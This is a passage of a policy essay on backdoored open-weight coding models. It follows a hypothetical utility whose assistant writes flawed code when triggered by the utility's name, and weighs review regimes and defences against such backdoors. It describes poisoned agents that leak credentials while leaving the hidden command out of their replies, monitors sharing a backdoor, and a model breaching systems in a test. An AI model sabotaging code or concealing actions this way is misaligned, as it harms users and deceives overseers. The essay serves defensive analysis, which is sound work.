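A company can reduce the damage from a backdoor without knowing it exists. Matsuoka recommends controls that work independently of the model, because a hidden instruction can do only what the surrounding software permits. For example, an agent without permission to delete protected data can't delete it, no matter how the trigger reaches the agent.

A separate program should check each command against fixed rules before running it. Calder Water could let the assistant read one project, write to a separate copy and run tests on an isolated machine. The assistant would have no passwords for the control system, no general internet access and no power to approve its own work. These limits would have blocked the poisoned agents that Pallakonda and colleagues built to send out credentials, unless the attacker's address was on the approved list.

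However, permissions would not stop the backdoor in the coding assistant, because the damage comes from code that the assistant writes and the utility's engineers install themselves. The utility therefore has to review that code.

A security scanner and a human reviewer should both examine any code that could affect the pumps. Suppose the utility sends 50 requests a day, and the backdoor is as strong as the one in *Poison with Style*. About 45 of the answers would then contain a flaw, compared with about three if the backdoor was never triggered. If reviewers caught 80% of the flaws, they would miss about nine each day, but they would find about 36, far more than ordinary mistakes would explain.

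An attacker could make the pattern less obvious by planting flaws less often. If 10% of answers were flawed instead of the usual 5.8%, and the reviewers caught every flaw, the utility would need about 230 requests, or about five days' work, for an 80% chance of noticing the increase with a 5% false alarm rate. The utility would also need to know the usual rate, which it could estimate by sending similar requests with its name replaced.

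A count like this depends on good logs. They should record the model's hash, the files it read, the commands it ran and the code it produced. The assistant must not be able to edit them, and its summary can't replace them, since Pallakonda and colleagues' agents never mentioned the hidden command in their replies. If someone later finds a backdoor, they can use the logs to identify which code needs rewriting.

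Backups need the same protection. In a hypothetical attack that Matsuoka describes, agents damage a company's files and its backups because the same credentials control both. Even an undamaged backup can bring the problem back if it contains the hidden instruction, so the company has to clean stored memory and plug-ins as well as replace the model.

A second model can also review the code, with people examining whatever it objects to. It should come from a different developer and a different base model, or it might have the same backdoor. Suppose it catches 90% of planted flaws when it is clean, and none when it has the same backdoor. If there is a 10% chance of that, its overall chance of missing a flaw is

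0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 19%

instead of 10%.

Models with different brand names are not necessarily independent. Composer 2 and Kimi, for example, share a base model. In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) also accuse six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of training on answers from American models such as Claude and GPT. Two models with similar training might overlook the same flaws, although a backdoor in one would not necessarily pass to the other.

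### Reporting a suspected backdoor

One insecure program looks like an ordinary mistake, so a utility might fix it and tell nobody. A central body that collected reports could notice if one customer was getting far more flaws than the rest.

Current law does little to support such a body. The duty to report serious incidents under the EU's AI Act would not cover a small coding assistant, and Congress has not passed Warner's bill, which would set up a national incident database. The House committees also recommend more sharing of threat information.

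A useful incident report would describe the harm, include an input that reproduces it, and list the model's hashes, the surrounding software and that software's settings. It should go to a regulator as well as the developer, in case the developer planted a backdoor.

Publishing the trigger would let others test their own copies, but it could also show attackers how to set off the backdoor. With closed software, a company often withholds the details until it has sent out a fix, but nobody can send a fix to every copy of an open-weight model. The regulator could warn hosts and the likely victims first, then publish within days. In this case the trigger is the utility's own name, so keeping it secret would not protect anyone for long.

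### What withdrawal can mean

A sharing site can remove the model and block any upload with the same hash. It can also remove derivatives that name the model as their base, though it may miss renamed ones. Cloud companies can stop running the model, which cuts off their customers at once.

A developer can withdraw a closed model quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It was able to do this because it controlled access to them. A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*),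 but the government could not switch off copies of open-weight models on private machines.

Developers and hosts can warn the owners of those copies, and could start with the customers they know. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, for example, requires a separate agreement with any business that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million, so Moonshot should be able to identify its largest hosts. A bill in Congress would publicise the risks of Chinese open models in general, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Calder Water would need a more specific warning that includes the hashes of the poisoned files and a list of known derivatives.

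Governments can also stop buying or using a model. According to MeriTalk, a bipartisan House bill called the No Adversarial AI Act would bar federal agencies from using AI made by companies with ties to the Chinese Communist Party and other foreign adversaries, unless they got special approval. The bill would not apply to a local utility.

Import rules could apply to private companies. Just Security suggests that the Commerce Department could stop American firms from hosting Chinese models through a programme that covers foreign technology. The department used the programme in June 2024 to ban products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, and in January 2025 to restrict a whole category of technology in connected vehicles. Both precedents depend on foreign control, so they would not help against a poisoned model from an American developer.

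In 2026 the administration was also reportedly considering an order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions, according to Lawfare.

Export rules are most useful before publication because they can prevent a release but cannot recall weights that are already public. *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that a US rule from early 2025 controlled the export of some model weights but exempted published ones, and that the Commerce Department began rescinding it that May. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that by July 2026 Beijing was considering export restrictions that could cover Chinese open-weight models.

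American courts might limit any of these orders that restrict publication. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech. An order against one file whose harm anyone can reproduce would probably be easier to defend than a ban on a country's models.

### Whether a ban can still work

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that governments can enforce a ban after the weights are public. People need a platform such as Hugging Face to get the files, or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, and American law applies to all of these companies. He says some people would still find copies, but ordinary companies would avoid them, as they avoid other illegal goods online. He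 adds that governments ban guns and copyright infringement even though some people break those laws.

The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues the opposite: "Once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes." Peng thinks a US ban would stop only legitimate American users, while bad actors abroad would download the model anyway. MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot easily reach foreign companies and data centres, and proposes cooperating with China on narrow, shared dangers. He would also require any model sold in the American market to comply with US safety rules, which would give the US government something to bargain with.

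MacCarthy's argument is much weaker for a small model than for a large one. At one byte per weight, a model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 405 gigabytes and needs expensive machines, so many users would have to rent the machines from a cloud company. A 13-billion-parameter model compressed to half a byte per weight takes up 6.5 gigabytes and can run on a good laptop.

The purpose of the ban matters even more. Peng's objection is strong when a model can help someone build a weapon, because the people the government most wants to stop are also the most determined to keep their copies. But the owner of a backdoored model is more likely to be its victim. Calder Water would delete the assistant as soon as it believed the warning, and so would most foreign utilities, whether or not American law applied to them. A credible warning may therefore do more than a ban to protect users from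 a backdoor, as long as they can find out which model they are running.

Deleting the model would not remove the code it had already written. Calder Water would still have to find and replace every insecure program in its systems, using the logs if it had kept them.

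## What review costs openness, and what openness gives to review

It would be better to find a backdoor before anyone downloads the model, because cleanup can't begin until somebody notices the harm. But a compulsory review would also delay every clean model, and most outside researchers can't start their own search for backdoors until the weights are public.

### The case for compulsory review

The argument for requiring a review assumes that publishing weights is irreversible, that users can't check a model for themselves, that developers may not know about a backdoor or may keep quiet about it, and that a review would find enough to justify the delay.

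Hardly anyone disputes that release is irreversible. In July 2026 more than 230 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI and Google, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter against restricting open models. Even these signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

In 2024, NTIA's *Recommendations* advised the US government to monitor open models and keep the option of restricting them later. NTIA saw too little evidence of how much risk open weights added, and thought a ban would cut off the research that could provide it. It also expected some warning, because what closed models can do now is a good guide to what open models will do later. It called the gap between them the "policymaking runway". The UK AI Security Institute estimates that this gap is now four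 to seven months for hacking skills, as cited in Hedlin (2026), *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

Testing one company's closed model doesn't show whether someone has poisoned another company's open one, so closed models give no early warning of backdoors, and NTIA's case for waiting is weaker here. But the victims of a backdoor want to delete the model, so warning them can undo some of the damage. The irreversibility of release is therefore a better argument for reviewing models for dangerous capabilities than for backdoors. It still matters for backdoors, because nobody can warn users until someone has found one.

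The letter's signatories would disagree that users can't check models, since they argue that open weights let organisations evaluate models for themselves and let many teams find flaws. They are right that cost is no obstacle, because Calder Water could test its own name for about ten cents. But a central review needs only one competent team to test the model once. Without it, thousands of infrastructure operators would each have to learn which model was inside the product they had bought, think of testing it, and recognise insecure code.

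Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that developers decide whether to release a model on their own judgement, with no shared standard. Before publishing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained copies of it to carry out malicious tasks, to see how dangerous the model could become. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Developers can also disclose problems late. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems during a security test, and MacCarthy notes that Meta disclosed this on 5 August 2026, almost four weeks after opening the model to the public.

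The best reply is that developers have reputations to protect, and that some arrange outside testing even when no law requires it. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the American company gave four organisations early access to its open-weight Inkling models. The testers looked for general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, help with weapons and cyberattacks, and behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. None of the four was assigned to look for a planted trigger, so voluntary testing seems to have the same gap as government testing.

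This premise is true, and compulsory review could fill that gap for honest developers, but review would help much less against a developer that planted the backdoor itself.

### Whether review finds enough to justify the delay

This is the weakest of the four premises. Suppose again that one model in 1,000 is poisoned, that the checks flag 90% of poisoned models and 5% of clean ones, and that reviewers can reproduce the harm for half of the poisoned models they flag. The delay for each poisoned model stopped is then

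length of review / (share poisoned × share flagged × share confirmed)

If each review takes 30 days, developers would wait a combined 30 / (0.001 × 0.9 × 0.5), or about 67,000 days, for each poisoned model that the review stopped. That is about 183 years, spread over some 2,200 models.

That could still be worthwhile. A month's wait would barely affect a hobbyist, and sabotage at a water utility could do great harm. But 30 days is a long delay for a company whose competitors release new models every few months, and the one-in-1,000 figure is only a guess.

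A regulator could cut the delay sharply by holding most models for only three days and extending the review to 30 days for those it flags. About 5% of models would get the extension, so the average wait would be

3 + 0.051 × 27 ≈ 4.4 days

That is about a seventh of the original delay. The review would catch just as many poisoned models if the three-day checks work as well as longer ones would.

Finishing the automated part in three days looks feasible. The search of 5,000 customer names produces about 150 million tokens, which a server generating 5,000 tokens a second would finish in just over eight hours. Reproducing a harm takes longer because people have to judge the results, but only flagged models would need this. A short compulsory check with extensions seems reasonable, but making every model wait a month while reviewers look for backdoors seems hard to justify.

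### Objections that apply only to dangerous capabilities

Critics often say that reviewing an open model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around the safeguards on closed models, for example by fine-tuning them, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. His comparison is imperfect because a closed model's provider can watch for misuse and cut off a customer.

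A better answer is to test the model without its safeguards, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. It trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests, and these gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open models did.

The objection does not hold for backdoor checks, which protect honest users who download the original model and don't want to alter it. A stranger could poison another copy later, but users can avoid that copy by comparing its hash with the original's, and the risk is no reason to leave the original unchecked.

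Thinking Machines also justified its release by noting that models at least as strong in the dangerous areas were already available to download. This reasoning is sensible for weapons, since one more model of the same ability changes little, but it doesn't apply to backdoors. A backdoored coding assistant would still harm Calder Water even if a hundred clean ones were on the market.

The objection that foreign developers will ignore the rule also depends on what the review is for. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including Kimi K3 and the latest from DeepSeek. If one unreviewed model can help people build a weapon, reviewing all the others achieves little. A backdoor check is still useful when it covers only part of the market, because buyers can choose a model that has passed it. American reviewers can also download a Chinese model the day it comes out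 and scan it without the developer's cooperation, although they would have no training records and couldn't start before release.

The supply of Chinese models may not last in any case. Beijing has discussed limits on foreign access that go as far as barring public release of the most advanced models, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

### Objections that apply to backdoors too

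The burden on small developers is a serious objection to any review, and that burden is harder to avoid when the review checks for backdoors. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a US law that would require government evaluation of the most capable models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that the blueprint's audits and evaluations would act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up trying to reach the frontier, depending on where the threshold is set and who pays.

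A high threshold solves this for dangerous capabilities. The framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed the same month would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The maker of the Calder Water assistant would almost certainly be exempt. The framework's four risk categories also leave out backdoors, though a large developer would have to report malicious, unauthorised changes to a model's weights within 15 days of discovering them.

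If a regulator removed the threshold so that review could catch small poisoned models, the fixed costs would weigh most heavily on small developers. A $50,000 review would cost more than the roughly $34,000 of computing used to train the 13-billion-parameter model in the poisoning experiments, but would add less than 0.1% to the $62 million estimate for Llama 3.1 405B. The regulator should therefore pay for a basic check itself, or offer it free to small developers.

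Large firms with closed models could gain even if the rules exempt open ones. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports a concern that customers will turn to "government-approved" closed models if open ones can't get the same approval. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones in the US and give other countries the lead in open models.

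A backdoor check should cover both open-weight and closed models. Somebody could poison a closed model just as easily, and outsiders would be less likely to find out. Applying the same standard to both would also remove much of the commercial advantage that closed developers would gain if only open-weight models were reviewed. Only the timing needs to differ, because a closed developer can still repair its model after release.

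The fear that officials will use secret criteria for political ends is hard to dismiss after the summer of 2026. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June, then lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a first for an American company, and the two were in a legal battle. These events don't prove that officials were punishing Anthropic, but outsiders can't rule it out when the criteria are secret.

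Officials may also control which results the public sees. Within days of the June order, they reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. CAISI still published assessments of two Chinese models in July, so either the instruction had exceptions or it did not last.

How far this objection applies to backdoors depends on the evidence. If officials say they have found an input that makes a model write sabotaged code, anyone with the weights can try it, so a false claim would soon fall apart. But nobody can refute an unexplained alarm from a secret scanner. An official who wanted to delay a disfavoured company could simply keep running scanners until one raised an alarm. With 20 independent scanners, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one alarm on a clean model is

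1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The regulator should commit to a set of checks before it sees the model, and the law should limit how long an unexplained alarm can delay a release.

Anthropic suggests further protections, under which the agency might have to ask a court to impose a remedy, act only on violations listed in the law, and treat models of equal ability alike. There may be constitutional reasons for such protections. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but still classify restrictions on open release as a prior restraint, an official order that stops publication in advance. Vagle would build free-speech protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights count as speech.

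### What outsiders can add

Once the weights are public, people who distrust the official reviewer can examine the model themselves. They can also repeat a finding on exactly the same file, as several people tried to do with CrowdStrike's results on DeepSeek-R1. If a model is only available online, the provider could change it between the two tests.

Outsiders can also keep testing an open-weight model with new detectors long after the official review has ended, provided somebody has kept a copy of the weights. The activation-matching method that Haselhorst and colleagues described in 2026 worked on Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had published in 2024. No review in 2024 could have used that method.

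Having many teams helps most when they use different methods. If 20 teams each had an independent 10% chance of finding a backdoor, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

But if all 20 ran the same scanner and it could not detect that kind of backdoor, none of them would find it. A regulator that wants outside help should therefore encourage unusual approaches and publish failed searches along with successful ones.

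Microsoft and the other signatories compare open weights to open-source software, where public scrutiny has often worked better than secrecy. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* argues that the comparison fails because users can easily remove a model's guardrails. For backdoors, the more important difference is that nobody can read weights the way programmers read source code, so extra reviewers help less when none of them knows where to look.

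Outside attention is also uneven. Many researchers examine a new DeepSeek or Qwen model, but a coding assistant with a few hundred downloads may get no scrutiny. Automatic scanning on sharing sites reaches more models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Guardian, a commercial scanner that has found vulnerabilities in thousands of models on Hugging Face. Guardian looks for threats such as backdoors built into a model's architecture. It would probably miss a backdoor that exists only in the learned weights, like the one in the Calder Water assistant.

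### What public weights leave out

Public weights do not reveal the training data. NTIA's 2024 *Policy Approaches* notes that the benefit of publishing weights may depend on what else the developer publishes, and that model documentation varies widely in detail. An outsider might discover that the assistant writes worse code for Calder Water but be unable to tell whether the cause was a web page in the training data, an engineer or company policy.

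The industry letter contains a partial remedy, although it doesn't mention backdoors. Its signatories ask the government to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods for training models. If a developer trained only on a public dataset, outsiders could search that dataset for the utility's name. They would still need training records to check that the developer had used nothing else.

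Özcan and colleagues warn that releasing data and code along with the weights also gives attackers more to work with. Giving the training data to examiners in confidence would avoid most of that risk, but then the public could not repeat the examiners' search.

Attackers can also study public weights and scanners, and use what they learn to make the next backdoor harder to find. But this is a weak reason to keep weights secret, because attackers can practise on their own models.

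### Comparing ways to run a review

The following table rates six designs. The ratings are rough judgements, because nobody has tested any of these designs on poisoned models.

| Design | Delay | Chance of finding a backdoor | Effect on small developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period with no veto | Fixed, such as 21 days | Moderate, if the agency has time to look | Little paperwork, but the wait can hurt |
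| Vetted examiners get the weights first | One or more weeks, partly during launch preparations | Highest, especially with training records | Heavy unless someone else pays |
| Hosted service first, weights later | None for the service; days to months for the weights | Low for a rare trigger | Heavy, because they must pay for servers |
| Tiers by capability | None for most models | Low, because small models escape | Light |
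| Tiers by use | None for publication; some for sensitive users | Good for the uses covered | Light, as users do much of the work |
| Procurement standards | None for publication | Depends on the tests required | Light, unless they sell to government |

Senator Warner's bill would set a notice period, giving testers at least 21 days but no veto. OpenAI's blueprint also has no veto, and would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan objects to this and suggests a limited extension instead, because review would otherwise be weakest when the agency was busiest. For example, an agency that can examine three models at a time, for 30 days each, can examine about 36 a year. If developers submitted 60, about 24 would be released unexamined.

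The lack of a veto is a serious weakness when a model could help someone build a weapon, because a warning will not stop people who want the model for that purpose. It matters less when a model has a backdoor, because honest users will avoid the model if the agency publishes an input that reproduces the harm. But the agency has to be allowed to publish that input, and Warner's bill mainly provides for guidance to the developer.

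For the most capable models, Özcan and colleagues propose giving the weights only to approved researchers, as the UK Biobank does with medical data. They see this as an alternative to full release when a model is too risky to publish. A backdoor review could use the same arrangement temporarily. For example, ten teams with different methods might have the weights for two weeks before everyone else gets them. Some of the scrutiny that openness provides would then happen while there was still time to stop the release.

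Someone has to choose and pay the review teams. Anthropic suggests that highly rated evaluators could be assigned to developers at random, so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient. Khan points out that government staff could assess the roughly five frontier laboratories themselves, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. Government assessment is much less realistic for the many small developers of open models.

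Moonshot planned to offer Kimi K3 as a hosted service before releasing its weights. Thinking Machines would add a stage in which customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers, where the company can monitor its use and still withdraw it. Hosting a model first is a good way to learn how people misuse it.

A hosted trial is a poor way to find a backdoor with a narrow target, because the target may not take part. A utility that won't send its control software to someone else's server, for example, will probably skip the trial and wait to download the model. The developer also holds the usage logs, so they are no help if the developer planted the backdoor.

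Özcan and colleagues propose tiers that would require stronger evidence of safety for more capable models and leave most models open. Safety institutes would set the thresholds with experts in fields such as critical infrastructure. Capability is difficult to measure, however. NTIA noted in 2024 that Llama 3 8B did better on several benchmarks than Llama 2 70B, a model almost nine times its size. Even if capability could be measured perfectly, it would be the wrong basis for sorting models by backdoor risk.

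Sorting models by use works better. Anyone could download the coding assistant at once, but Calder Water would need a backdoor check before using it on software for the pumps. Only the users with the most to lose would have to wait. The main weakness is that the utility has to know which model its supplier has used.

**Procurement standards.** A government can require backdoor checks on the models it buys. This covers both foreign and domestic models and doesn't delay anyone's publication. OpenAI's blueprint includes a procurement requirement, but Khan says it relies on evaluation methods that do not exist yet. A backdoor standard could start by requiring only an itemised certificate. The government should accept certificates from any laboratory that does well in blind trials, so that the standard doesn't become a list of favoured companies.

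The government could also offer developers something in return for review. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) proposes such a trade with the leading American laboratories, which want protection from competition law so they can cooperate against security threats. In exchange, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. A known date would help reviewers prepare, but the evaluations would have to test for backdoors. Small developers also have little use for this legal protection.

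For backdoors, the most promising combination is a free automated check of about three days on new base models, a longer review by vetted examiners of any model it flags, and stricter requirements for buyers in critical infrastructure. The check should leave out most fine-tuned copies because there are too many to examine. It would delay small developers by a few days. Calder Water would be protected only if its name was on the list or its own engineers ran the test.
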